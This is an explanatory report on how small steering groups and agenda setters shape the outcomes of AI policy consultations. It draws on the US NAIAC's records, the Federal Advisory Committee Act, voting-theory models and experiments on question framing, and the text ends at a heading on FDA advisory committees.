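# How small steering groups shape the outcomes of AI consultations

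## What steering groups decide and what the law requires of them

Governments that want outside advice on artificial intelligence usually run a stakeholder consultation, in which a public body asks affected or expert parties for advice before it decides. Some consultations are open calls for written comments. Others run through an advisory committee, a body with outside members that advises a government but does not make decisions. Many people may take part, but a much smaller group does the preparatory work, such as turning a broad question into a list of topics, inviting speakers, writing a draft or summing up the replies. This report calls any such group a steering group, whether it is a subcommittee, a working group, a task force, a panel of chairs or a secretariat.

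A consultation has five control points, stages at which a few people can settle something that everyone later takes as given. They are the remit (the written statement of what a body must do and what it may not consider), the questions and options, the choice of who is heard, the first draft, and the summary of replies. The US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a useful running example because many of its drafts, agendas and minutes are public. It first met in May 2022. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its members, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, administers it.

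### The control points at NAIAC

Congress set NAIAC's remit in the U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, which lists thirteen topics on which the committee must advise the President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office for federal AI work. The topics include American competitiveness, the workforce and legal accountability. Agency staff can add to such a list without going back to Congress. On NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, officials now say they may also ask members about topics in America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy.

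Even with thirteen topics to cover, someone still has to do most of the agenda setting, which means deciding which questions and options a body considers and in what order. NAIAC left much of this to working groups. According to its *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), it began with five groups that followed the statutory headings, then redrew them in its second year. By April 2024 each had between four and six people. A NIST employee, the Designated Federal Officer, also approves or calls every meeting and prepares and approves every agenda, under NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024).

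The same small groups chose many of the speakers. For a panel on AI and science in February 2024, the working group on AI's future brought in people from Google, Microsoft, Caltech, Carnegie Mellon and NASA. To find out whether police could cope with field tests of AI tools, NAIAC's Law Enforcement Subcommittee visited the Miami Police Department, where one of its own members was assistant chief. FedScoop reported in *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say* that the subcommittee's chair, the law professor Jane Bambauer, expected scepticism but found that Miami had tested its tools without much trouble. One willing department with a seat on the subcommittee is weak evidence about American policing in general. But it was an obvious place to start, and most choices about whom to hear probably seem just as obvious to the people making them.

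The working groups also wrote the first drafts. The summary of replies is the least conspicuous point of control at NAIAC, because the committee heard from dozens of people rather than thousands. The minutes still reduce each science panellist's talk to one sentence, though anyone who doubts a sentence can watch the recording. In an open call with thousands of submissions, hardly anyone will read the originals, so the decision-maker knows them only through the summary.

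### From a subcommittee's draft to a vote

Congress told NAIAC's chair to create the Law Enforcement Subcommittee. By spring 2024 it had ten members, including the Miami officer, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer, several academics, and employees of Palantir and Rank One Computing, two companies that sell to police. On 22 February 2024 the subcommittee brought the full committee a roadmap of its future work and three recommendations from its working group on processes, which had four members as of April 2024.

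The three recommendations concerned the inventories in which federal agencies list their uses of AI. Agencies could leave out "common commercial products" and "sensitive law enforcement" uses. The subcommittee wanted both exceptions narrowed, and it wanted federal police to publish policies for their high-risk tools. NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024) give an unusually close view of what a parent committee does with a draft like this:

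- Members asked why the subcommittee had chosen to narrow the commercial exception when it could have proposed a new duty to report risky tools. The subcommittee answered that it preferred to work within the existing framework, which applies to every federal agency. The committee then voted on the narrower option, the only one before it.
- The draft would have made claims to the police exception subject to "external review". The two bodies agreed to write "oversight" in its place, to signal that the reviewers would be government officials.
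- One member, David Danks, saw a tension between publishing policies for all high-risk tools and exempting sensitive ones from disclosure. The committee cut the duty back: agencies would write a policy for every such tool but publish it only where the tool belonged in the inventory.
- Another member, Liz O'Sullivan, raised regular audits of the inventories and disclosure to criminal defendants. The subcommittee treated both as possible future work. It did accept three additions O'Sullivan proposed to the contents of the use policies.

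Nobody voted against any of the four documents. On the roadmap, eighteen of the nineteen members who voted approved "with edits", and at least one of the committee's edits was substantive. But the subcommittee made the larger choices, to focus on inventories and to use exceptions as the means of change, and the committee kept them.

Some drafts take longer. The subcommittee showed the full committee its field-testing paper in May 2024, the committee passed the recommendations with edits in July, and the findings followed in September. Other drafts may never be published. In July 2024 the subcommittee prepared *Discussing a Framework for the Responsible Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) for the full committee's review. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025), an archive list of the committee's published work as of 21 January 2025, does not include such a framework. The list includes no explanation,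 and the committee may have either dropped the paper or not yet finished work on it.

NAIAC's last known report was a set of recommendations for the incoming Trump administration. A working group that the committee convened in late 2024 put it together, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025). The full committee had a draft on its agenda in October and a short version in December, and it approved the report on 28 January 2025. The Federal Register notice had announced a three-hour meeting, but NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Draft Agenda* (2025) scheduled only one hour, with fifty minutes to deliberate and vote on ten subject areas, or about five minutes each. Members had seen earlier versions, so their review had begun before the meeting.

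NAIAC (2025), the text that went to the vote, shows how much a drafting group settles before anyone debates a recommendation. The drafters wrote that they had developed the advice to align with the new administration's stated priorities, and they tied its main themes in footnotes to executive orders from Trump's first term. They also credited Trump with signing the committee's founding law on 20 December 2019, but the law dates from 1 January 2021, when Congress enacted it over his veto. Advisers are entitled to write for the reader they have, but aligning the advice with the administration's priorities was a decision about framing, and by late January there was little time left to revisit it.

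NAIAC still exists, at least formally. The Commerce Department ended fourteen of its discretionary advisory committees in February 2025 and let four more committees lapse that September, but the department's *Federal Advisory Committees* page still listed NAIAC as active in September 2026. Its charter runs until September 2028. A NIST page last updated on 22 July 2026 listed no scheduled meetings, invited nominations for new members, and offered the current membership list only on request. Neither page shows any advice from the committee since the January 2025 vote.

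### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The public can follow NAIAC this closely because of the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA). Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, trace the law to concern in Congress that advisory committees had multiplied without consistent rules and largely out of public view. In 1970 a House committee called for a government-wide policy on them. Two years later a Senate committee warned that, without public scrutiny, advisers could influence federal decision-makers in ways that did not serve the public interest.

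The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers a group that the President or a federal agency establishes or "utilizes" to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee. An agency legally "utilizes" a group when it manages or controls the group. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Act covered 1,021 committees, 58% of which Congress had required by statute.

The law requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced, both in points of view and in the functions the committee has to perform. Because balance depends partly on those functions, an agency has to include fewer viewpoints when the committee's task is narrower. For NAIAC, Congress named the sectors to draw from, including universities, companies, civil rights and disability rights organisations, and federal laboratories. Twelve of the 23 members in NAIAC's May 2024 list worked for companies or a software trade association,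 and one worked for a trade union federation.

Before an advisory committee meets, it needs a charter that sets out its mission and duties. The agency files the charter with Congress and with the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees across the government. Meetings must be open and announced in advance, and the agency must keep minutes. The public can inspect the committee's records, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law.

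Separate ethics rules govern individual members. Those appointed for their own expertise count as special government employees, who file confidential financial disclosures and are bound by conflict-of-interest law. Those appointed as representatives speak openly for an interest. NIST (2025) reminded would-be nominees that registered lobbyists cannot serve in an individual capacity. At the February 2024 meeting, Ashley Llorens, a Microsoft executive, recused himself from the vote on common commercial products, but the minutes do not record why.

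### The subcommittee exemption

These requirements all bind NAIAC itself, but they generally don't bind the four or five people who write its drafts. Whether the Act covers a small group depends on three questions, in this order.

1. *Did the President or an agency set up or control the group in order to get advice?* If not, the Act does not apply. Small size is no escape in itself, because Congress wrote subcommittees and "other subgroups" into the definition of an advisory committee.
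2. *Who receives the group's work?* A subcommittee that advises the President, an agency or an official directly comes under the Act. One that reports only to a parent committee is generally outside it, and can meet in private without notice.
3. *Does the parent deliberate on what it receives?* If the parent will adopt the subcommittee's advice without further deliberation, the subcommittee's own meetings must be open.

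These rules are in sections 102-3.35 and 102-3.145 of title 41 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which GSA last revised in 2024. An agency may choose to apply any part of the Act to a subcommittee.

Whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act covers a subcommittee can depend on whether it advises the government directly or through its parent committee. By statute, NAIAC's Law Enforcement Subcommittee "shall provide advice to the President", which on its own would seem to bring it under the Act. But in the charter, NIST wrote that the subcommittee advises the President "through the Committee". NIST also barred all subcommittees from giving advice or work products directly to the government, and required the full committee to deliberate and agree before any recommendation goes out. That wording exempts the subcommittee from the Act, though it still held public meetings in January and April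 2024. The Energy Department's Climate Working Group, which reported directly to the department in 2025, ended up in court over the Act's requirements.

The exemption began with a lawsuit over the President's Private Sector Survey on Cost Control, better known as the Grace Commission after its chairman, the businessman J. Peter Grace. President Reagan had asked it to find savings in federal programmes. An executive committee led the survey, and task forces below it gathered facts, did the statistical work and wrote preliminary reports. The National Anti-Hunger Coalition argued that the Act covered the task forces as well as the executive committee. In 1983 a federal district court in Washington disagreed, and the appeals court upheld the ruling.

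GSA (2001) quotes the district court as accepting that the task forces were "intimately involved" in gathering information and formulating possible recommendations. The court still held that the Act did not cover them, because it applied to groups that advise the government and not to groups "performing staff functions" for the advisers. Under this reasoning, helping to shape advice does not bring a group under the Act if another group delivers it.

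There is a decent case for that line. Nobody would expect paid staff to do the same work in public, and people test ideas more freely when half-formed ones will not appear in the minutes. But an executive committee reading a finished report is poorly placed to notice what the task force left out.

GSA took years to apply the ruling to its own rules. Its earlier regulation contradicted the ruling by requiring subcommittees that did not function independently of their parent to follow every requirement of the Act except the charter. In January 2000 GSA proposed to drop this requirement, arguing that Congress had created no category between advisory committees, which have all the Act's duties, and other groups, which have none. Twenty of the 26 commenters came from the executive branch, whose agencies run the committees, but many commenters still objected to the language on subcommittees. GSA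 kept the exemption in the final rule of July 2001 but added a section on subcommittees and a warning that parent committees may not "rubber-stamp" a subcommittee's advice, because that would deprive the public of its chance to follow the deliberations.

The parent committee's deliberation is the safeguard against a steering group deciding everything in private, but the rule sets no standard for how much deliberation is enough. NAIAC's February 2024 session would meet any reasonable standard. A fifty-minute session on ten subjects is harder to judge, and would be harder still without the earlier discussions in October and December. Proposals to extend the open-meeting rules to subcommittees respond to this gap.

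### Capture, influence and framing

Capture occurs when people repeatedly and knowingly steer policy away from the public interest and towards the interest of a regulated industry. A single bad recommendation is therefore not capture, and neither is mistakenly judging a technology in industry's favour. Advice that industry likes is not capture either if it also serves the public.

Ordinary influence is much broader. A member who changes the committee's mind with a good argument has influenced it, which is why committees have members. Danks did this in February 2024, and the recommendation became more coherent but less demanding. Expertise, by contrast, is knowledge that the committee needs and may be able to get only from people with a stake. The Miami police knew what a field test costs a police department. A company that sells facial recognition knows where its product fails. The problem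 arises when nobody else in the room can check what they say, because the committee then cannot separate their expertise from their interests.

A membership list therefore cannot establish capture. NAIAC's company majority justifies closer scrutiny of its advice. But the same committee voted in favour of making federal police disclose more about their AI tools, and in January 2025 it asked for more money for NIST's AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. Neither position seems to obviously favour industry, although a sceptic could reply that large developers sometimes welcome government testing that smaller rivals find burdensome.

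A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how someone presents a question or option. A lopsided question produces one whether a tired official or a lobbyist wrote it. NAIAC's inventory recommendations may be an example. In February 2024 the subcommittee proposed to "narrow" the exceptions. Members wanted the titles to make clear that the aim was more reporting, and the archive now lists them as "Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting" each exception. The new wording makes the same proposal sound like an addition. Whether any reader responded differently is unknown, because nobody ran a split-sample test, in which researchers give randomly chosen halves of the respondents different versions of a question and compare the answers.

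### Evidence that a group changed an outcome

The strongest evidence that a steering group made a difference comes from comparing two bodies that faced the same question with different steering groups, or one body's work with and without a steering group. Consultations seldom allow such a comparison. For example, nobody gave a second committee NAIAC's thirteen topics to see whether it would also recommend a national literacy campaign.

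A traceable change of text is easier to find. When "external review" becomes "oversight" and the minutes record who agreed to it and why, there is little doubt about the cause. Similarly, GSA explained in its 2001 rule that it had added the section on subcommittees in response to comments. The method is weaker for words that stay the same. If a working group's paragraph reaches the final report unchanged, the full committee may have deferred to the drafters, or it may have wanted that wording itself.

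A change in advice after a change in members also suggests that membership affects the advice, as in the dispute over the federal vaccine committee after the health secretary replaced its members in 2025. This inference is strongest when the evidence before the committee stayed roughly constant. NAIAC's members serve at the discretion of the Secretary of Commerce, so the same comparison could become possible there, but only if the committee issued new advice.

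Agreement between advice and policy does not show influence, though advisory bodies like to cite it. In its "Adoptions to Date" section, the Year-Two report pairs NAIAC's recommendations with actions by the Biden White House. Some pairs look plausible, such as the committee's May 2023 proposal for Chief AI Officers in federal agencies, which the President's executive order required that October. But the same officials were reading many other proposals, and the report contains no evidence of which one persuaded them. In another pair, on a national research computing resource, the passage from the order credits the recommendations of a different body, the task force Congress had set up for that purpose. NAIAC also noted that the White House had implemented its December 2023 recommendation for an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, but the Commerce Department had announced that institute at the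 start of November, a month before the committee's advice.

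## Formal models and experiments on agenda control and framing

Researchers can seldom tell from a real consultation what a different steering group would have produced, but theorists can model it. They hold each committee member's preferences fixed, change only the order of business, and work out what the committee would decide. Experimenters can do much the same with paid volunteers. Most of this work is about legislatures and local referendums, where people vote, so it applies much better to AI consultations that hold votes than to those that don't.

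### A vote with no stable winner

Suppose an advisory committee has to choose among three policies for advanced AI models. Under licensing, developers need a government permit before they release a model. Under disclosure, they only have to publish safety information. The remaining option is the status quo. The committee has three blocs of equal size, with these rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
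|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Licensing | Disclosure | Status quo |
| Bloc 2 | Disclosure | Status quo | Licensing |
| Bloc 3 | Status quo | Licensing | Disclosure |

In pairwise comparisons, Blocs 1 and 3 prefer licensing to disclosure, Blocs 1 and 2 prefer disclosure to the status quo, and Blocs 2 and 3 prefer the status quo to licensing. Each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so the majority's preferences form what theorists call a voting cycle, even though each bloc's own ranking is consistent.

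Let the chair put two of the options to a vote and then set the winner against the one left over. If members simply vote for the option they like better each time, the results are:

- *Licensing last.* Disclosure beats the status quo, then licensing beats disclosure.
- *Disclosure last.* The status quo beats licensing, then disclosure beats the status quo.
- *Status quo last.* Licensing beats disclosure, then the status quo beats licensing.

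The option that enters last always wins, so a chair can get whichever of the three they prefer by putting it last. No member has to change their mind, and a majority approves each step.

The cycle depends on bloc 3, whose members would accept a strict rule or no rule but rank disclosure last because they see it as a half-measure. If they ranked it second, disclosure would beat both rivals and the voting order would no longer matter. Cycles can therefore arise only when some members' views don't fit on a single scale from lax to strict, and some people do hold such views about AI.

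*Agendas and Strategic Voting* (Holt and Anderson, 1999) describes a classroom exercise in which students vote on which projects to fund. Several different agendas produce a cycle and an inefficiently high level of public spending. The students then work out for themselves, within a single class, how to manipulate the result.

Real policies differ in several ways at once, such as how strict a rule is, which companies it covers and who enforces it. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that majority preferences typically cycle in such settings, and that a chair who controls the sequence of proposals can then lead the committee from any starting point to any outcome, including one that most members dislike, through a series of majority votes.

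### Members who look ahead

The chair in McKelvey's model relies on myopic voting, in which members vote at each stage for the option they like better and ignore what comes next. Members who look ahead vote strategically and can upset the chair's plan.

When licensing comes last in the voting order, bloc 2 can see that disclosure, its favourite, would lose the second vote to licensing, its worst outcome, while the status quo would beat licensing. Bloc 2 therefore votes for the status quo in the first round, and the committee adopts no new rule.

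A chair who wants licensing and expects members to vote strategically can still get it by putting disclosure last. Members will then see that disclosure would beat the status quo in the final vote but lose to licensing. Their opening vote between the status quo and licensing is therefore really a choice between disclosure and licensing, and blocs 1 and 3 choose licensing. If the chair has misjudged the members and they vote myopically, the same order produces disclosure.

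The chair has to know whether members vote myopically or strategically. In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, Eckel and Holt (1989) tested how people vote in committees that follow a fixed sequence of two-way votes. Their volunteers voted myopically at first and became more strategic with experience. Letting the same people meet again with the same preferences increased strategic voting more than announcing how many members held each set of preferences. The laboratory experiments in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* also went against the common assumption that decision-makers generally vote strategically.

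Members can learn to counteract an agenda, but they seem to need practice on the same problem. A standing committee that returns to similar questions several times a year might get that practice, but someone who answers one open call for comments won't.

### One proposal and a fallback

Many steering groups give the parent body a single text to accept or reject, rather than running a sequence of votes. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled this situation for public spending. In their model, an agenda setter who always wants to spend more has the sole power to make a proposal, such as a school superintendent who drafts a budget for a local referendum. If the voters reject the proposal, spending reverts to a fallback, which might be zero or last year's level.

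The same logic applies to the strictness of a rule. Suppose policies range from 0, no regulation, to 10, the strictest regulation anyone has suggested. The setter wants 10, and the median member, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, wants 5. Everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal and votes yes when indifferent, so a proposal passes whenever the median member accepts it.

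| Fallback | What the median member accepts | Setter's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | None | 6 |

The median member is at 5. With a fallback of 2, they will accept anything up to 8, which is equally far from 5, so the setter proposes 8. With a fallback of 0, the setter gets everything it wants. As long as the fallback is below the median, raising it lowers the outcome. For example, a stricter fallback of 4 produces a laxer outcome of 6, because members have less to lose by rejecting the proposal.

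If the fallback is 6 instead, a majority of the committee would prefer 5, but the setter does not want to go lower and cannot get more than 6. It therefore proposes nothing, and the policy stays at 6. Keeping a proposal from being considered at all is called gatekeeping. It is hard to detect from outside because there is no vote to look up.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement that voters will approve, although under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the size of the new bridge would not depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a replacement so expensive that every voter would prefer a cheaper one.

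Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a way to test the model. Oregon allowed each school district to spend up to a certain limit without asking the voters, and the limit was the district's 1916 figure plus 6% for every year since. A district with a small 1916 base therefore had a very low fallback, often zero. If the model is right, that district should spend more than a similar district with a large base, whereas the 1916 base shouldn't matter if proposals compete. They were still developing the test when they published.

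Some of the model's assumptions favor the setter, which knows exactly what everyone wants and faces no rival proposals. If any member could propose an amendment, the committee would end up back at 5. In NAIAC's votes on the AI inventories, members amended the subcommittee's drafts but put up no rival option, so those votes fall somewhere between the model's take-it-or-leave-it vote and open competition.

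The model may understate what a steering group can do in one respect. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law fixes the fallback and the setter cannot change it, but the people who draft a consultation paper usually write the paragraph on what will happen if the government does nothing. If they describe the alternative to their proposal as chaos, readers without independent knowledge will treat the fallback as a 0 when it might be a 4. Well-informed respondents will not believe this, which is one reason it matters who replies.

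### Several proposals and a deadline

A setter with several rounds may do better still, though theorists long thought that strategic members significantly limited this gain. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that a setter who has to announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance cannot reach an outcome that the starting point "covers". One policy covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and everything that beats it also beats the other.

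*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that the setter announce the sequence in advance. The setter watches each vote before deciding what to propose next. In each round the committee chooses between the new proposal and the current default, and the winner becomes the next default. The last winner becomes policy. Members vote with later rounds in mind, and the setter cannot make binding promises about later proposals.

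Their worked example has four policies, called w, x, y and z, and the committee starts at z. With three voters, the rankings from best to worst can be:

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Setter | w, x, y, z |
| Voter 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Voter 2 | x, y, z, w |
| Voter 3 | y, z, w, x |

In the last round, the setter will propose the policy it likes best among those that can beat the current default. If the default is z, only y can win; if it is y, only x can win; and if it is x, the setter can get w. With two rounds left, the committee will therefore move two steps along this chain, so a default of z ends at x and a default of y ends at w.

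In the first of three rounds, the setter proposes y. Members can see that a yes vote leads eventually to w and a no vote to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote yes. The setter then proposes x and finally w, and both pass. The committee ends at w, the setter's favourite, even though all three voters prefer z, where they started. They cannot keep z because each knows that a majority would abandon it for y in the last round.

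If this setter had to fix the agenda in advance, the best outcome it could get from strategic voters would be x. It could not get w because z covers w, meaning that a majority prefers z to w and that y, the only policy that beats z, also beats w.

The setter gets its favourite policy from any starting point, given enough rounds and one condition on preferences. For every other policy, there must be an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call a problem that meets this condition manipulable. In the standard model, where members prefer policies closer to their own ideal point, the condition almost always holds once policies vary along three or more dimensions. It also holds whenever the setter can attach money or favours to proposals, and then three rounds are enough under simple majority voting.

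The condition fails when the options lie on a single scale. In the 0-to-10 example, a setter who starts from a fallback of 2 gets 8 whether there is one round or ten. A setter limited in this way gains by bundling the decision with other topics, even settled ones, because the bundle adds dimensions to the problem.

Deadlines also help the setter. In related models where talks can go on forever, the prospect of endless reconsideration severely limits the setter's power. A setter therefore prefers a moderate number of rounds to either a single round or an open-ended process, so it has a reason to invent a deadline where there isn't one.

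AI advice often comes as a package covering many subjects with a fixed deadline, as NAIAC's recommendations to the incoming Trump administration did. But the model also requires that the setter know what members want, be the only one who can make proposals, and put each revision to a binding vote.

### Why a committee might want a slanted subcommittee

These models treat the setter's power as a pure loss to everyone else. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel made the best-known opposing argument in *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* (1987). They observed that a legislature does not know exactly what its policies will do. A specialised committee can find out, but its members will make the effort only if they expect some influence in return.

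A simplified version with the same scale shows the trade-off. Suppose the parent committee wants an actual result of 5, but a rule is equally likely to turn out three points stricter or three points laxer in practice than it looks on paper. If the parent committee writes the rule without knowing which, it will miss by three points. A subcommittee has studied the matter and knows which way the error runs, but its members would like a result of 6. If the parent defers to them, it gets 6 every time and misses by one point. Deferring to a biased expert is better than deciding without the expert's knowledge, as long as the bias is smaller than the uncertainty.

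If the subcommittee wants 10 instead, the parent does better by ignoring it. The parent would then miss by three points, compared with five if it deferred. So the disagreement between the two kinds of model depends on how far the drafters' preferences are from those of the whole committee, and on how much the drafters know that the others could not find out elsewhere.

Gilligan and Krehbiel also concluded that a parent committee can sometimes do better by agreeing to limit its own amendments. If it always rewrites the draft to remove the slant, the specialists have less reason to do the research or to report it accurately. In *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991), Krehbiel adds that a mixed subcommittee, with specialists from opposite sides of an issue, gives the parent committee more information than one whose specialists all lean the same way, since each side can expose what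 the other leaves out.

This is a reasonable defence of subcommittees like NAIAC's. Law enforcement technology is technical, most members of the full committee did not work in policing, and the subcommittee included both police vendors and a civil liberties lawyer. The defence is weaker when one side supplies both the drafters and the evidence, because the parent committee cannot tell a real finding from a convenient one or estimate how slanted the findings are.

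### Agenda control in the laboratory

Charles Plott and Michael Levine came to study agenda influence through a flying club that had to choose the size and make-up of the fleet available to its members. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, members held strong and conflicting opinions, and the club was going to decide by majority vote in a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

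They then studied committees whose preferences they could control, and concluded that "within a range of circumstances" somebody who controls only the agenda can control the group's decision. They wrote that nobody yet knew the boundaries of that range or the exact principles behind the influence.

Committees that nobody is trying to steer provide a baseline for judging the effects of steering. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) ran a series of experiments on committees whose members had fixed preferences, and compared the results with predictions from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. The best predictor was the majority-rule equilibrium, the option that no majority would vote to replace. If such an option exists and the procedure is open, a committee tends to choose it.

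Almost forty years later, Plott and Merlob (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, tested whether someone could steer a committee away from that option by organising it into subcommittees. In each of two experiments, ten students at the California Institute of Technology had to choose one of fifteen options. The researchers gave each student a fixed ranking by paying different amounts for different outcomes, and students earned an average of $51 for the session.

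The researchers split the ten students into two subcommittees of five and gave each subcommittee seven options. The remaining option, which every student liked least, served as the default. Each subcommittee chose one option by majority vote, and then all ten students voted between those two. The researchers could decide who sat on each subcommittee and which options it considered, but they could not remove options from the full set or tell anyone how to vote.

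Option A would have beaten every other option in a vote of all ten students, but the researchers tried to get other options chosen. In one set-up they wanted B to win. They assigned A to a subcommittee in which a majority preferred G, so A never reached the final vote, and assigned B to a subcommittee where it was the strongest option. All ten students then chose between B and G, and B won.

Across the sessions that used this method, the committee chose the researchers' target in 27 of 30 final votes, compared with about two expected from random choice among fifteen options. The gap is large even though the votes are much less independent than their number suggests, since they came from only twenty people, who faced five set-ups three times each.

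In a second version the researchers kept the subcommittees and their options fixed, and changed only who was chair. Only the chair could second a motion, so the chair could keep any proposal from reaching a vote. This was much less effective. The committee chose the target in 10 of 30 final votes, close to the 12 that the theory predicted, and option A won nine times. Deciding who considers which question seems to have given the researchers more control than blocking individual proposals did, although they also used more information about the students' preferences in the first version.

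In a questionnaire afterwards, 80% of the students said the results of the first version accurately reflected the group's preferences, and 55% called it fair. For the version with a powerful chair, the figures were 25% and 15%. The students noticed the chair's power to block motions but mostly did not notice how members and questions were chosen, which had influenced the result far more.

Plott and Merlob attribute the success of the agenda control to myopic voting, and about 94% of votes went to the option the voter preferred. Unlike real committee members, the students could not talk to each other, and the researchers warn that informal coordination between the subcommittees could break the control. The researchers also knew everyone's preferences because they had assigned them, whereas a real secretariat has to guess, though it may guess rather well after a year of meetings and private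 calls.

Advisory committees often vote on recommendations that do not compete with each other, and the order can matter there too. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes, and the trades favoured proposals that came early. Chairs who could set the order did so to their own advantage. Other members punished them only weakly, because the chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did. Since a voting cycle instead favours the option introduced last, no position on an agenda is always best.

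### Question wording and discussion

Agenda control requires a vote, but wording can affect responses without one because it acts on each respondent separately. Researchers have measured wording effects with split-sample tests since the early days of opinion polling.

In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which 62% of respondents said the United States should not *allow* public speeches against democracy. When a comparable sample was asked whether it should *forbid* such speeches, 46% said it should, although the two answers are logically equivalent. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz suggested in 1986 that people without strong feelings read both "forbid" and "allow" as active steps and say no to either. In an AI consultation, asking whether the government should allow companies to release untested models would probably produce more apparent support for restrictions than asking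 whether it should forbid this.

Statements that invite people to agree have a similar problem. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), compared two versions of an item on crime. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions, and about 57% of the other group agreed with the reverse. Either version alone would have seemed to show that most people held the view it stated. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, and asking them to choose between the two causes in a single question removes this effect.

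Offering a list of options also changes people's answers. After the 2008 presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked American voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of the voters who heard a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered without a list. Voters who heard the list were free to give other answers, but only 8% did, while 43% of those without a list named an issue that wasn't on it. So an "other" box does little to make up for a narrow list.

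Changing how a risk is described can reverse the majority's choice. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard example in 1981, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When 152 respondents chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody, 72% took the certain option. Another 155 respondents chose between the same programmes described by the number of deaths, and only 22% took the certain option, under which 400 people would die.

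Discussion can weaken some of these effects. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had participants read an article that presented campaign finance reform as a matter of either free speech or the power of special interests. Participants adopted their article's framing if they did not discuss it afterwards, or discussed it only with people who had read the same version. The framing effect disappeared in groups that mixed readers of both versions. Ten days later, the researchers could no longer find the effect among participants who had not discussed the article.

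This result is encouraging for workshops and committee meetings, but discussion reduced the framing effect because participants had read competing frames. If a steering group writes the only background paper and everybody reads it, the meeting is more like the groups in which everyone had read the same version. An online form is worse, since respondents don't meet. The fading of the effect over ten days also helps little when respondents submit the form on the day they read it.

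### Results that apply without a vote

Most AI consultations end with a minister or an agency reading a summary, so the theorems about sequences of votes don't apply to them directly. The theorems apply best to committees that vote on drafts, as NAIAC did, but even there the parent committee can usually amend the drafts.

The cycle still matters because whoever writes the summary can choose which majority to report. If the three blocs from the first example ranked all the options at once in reply to an open call, an official could truthfully report that two-thirds of respondents prefer licensing to disclosure, that two-thirds prefer disclosure to the status quo, or that two-thirds prefer the status quo to licensing. Each statement points to a different policy. A table of full rankings would show the cycle that a sentence about "most respondents" hides.

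The result on fallbacks applies fairly well to consultations, since people judge a proposal against what they think will happen otherwise, whether or not they vote on it. A consultation paper that lists options, as the UK's 2024 paper on copyright and AI did, sets this comparison by how it describes the option of doing nothing. The result on gatekeeping applies too. A minister can pick something that isn't in the paper, but the paper will contain no analysis of it and, as Pew's list of five issues suggests, the replies will contain little support for it.

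The wording results are especially hard to apply to open calls, because respondents to an open call choose themselves. The figures above come mostly from samples of the general public or students, on subjects such as free speech and crime. They show that wording can move answers by 15 or 20 percentage points, or more, but not how far it would move answers to a given question about AI. The word "forbid" is unlikely to sway a trade association that spends weeks on its reply, but it might sway a member of the public who fills in the form in ten minutes, and campaigns can bring in thousands of such replies. Officials who want to know the effect of their own question's wording have to run a split-sample test on it.

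Fiorina and Plott got considerably different findings in their two conditions, and took this as a reason to doubt experiments whose subjects have little or no motivation. A company with a billion dollars at risk has far more reason than a student to look ahead, spot a manipulated agenda and organise against it, so laboratory results may overstate how easily a steering group could control such a company. But the company also has more reason to seek a place in the steering group. An unpaid academic on an advisory committee may be closer to the students, with a mild preference, limited time and no particular reason to ask who drew up the agenda.

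## Statistical studies of advisory committees and consultations

Researchers who study real committees can't assign members' preferences as experimenters do, so they rely on records of who sat on the committee, what the agency asked, how members voted and what the agency did next. They need many similar decisions to find a meaningful pattern. No AI advisory body has produced enough, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has. It asks committees of outside experts to vote on individual products, publishes the transcripts, and then makes a decision that anyone can compare with the vote.

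### How often the FDA follows its committees

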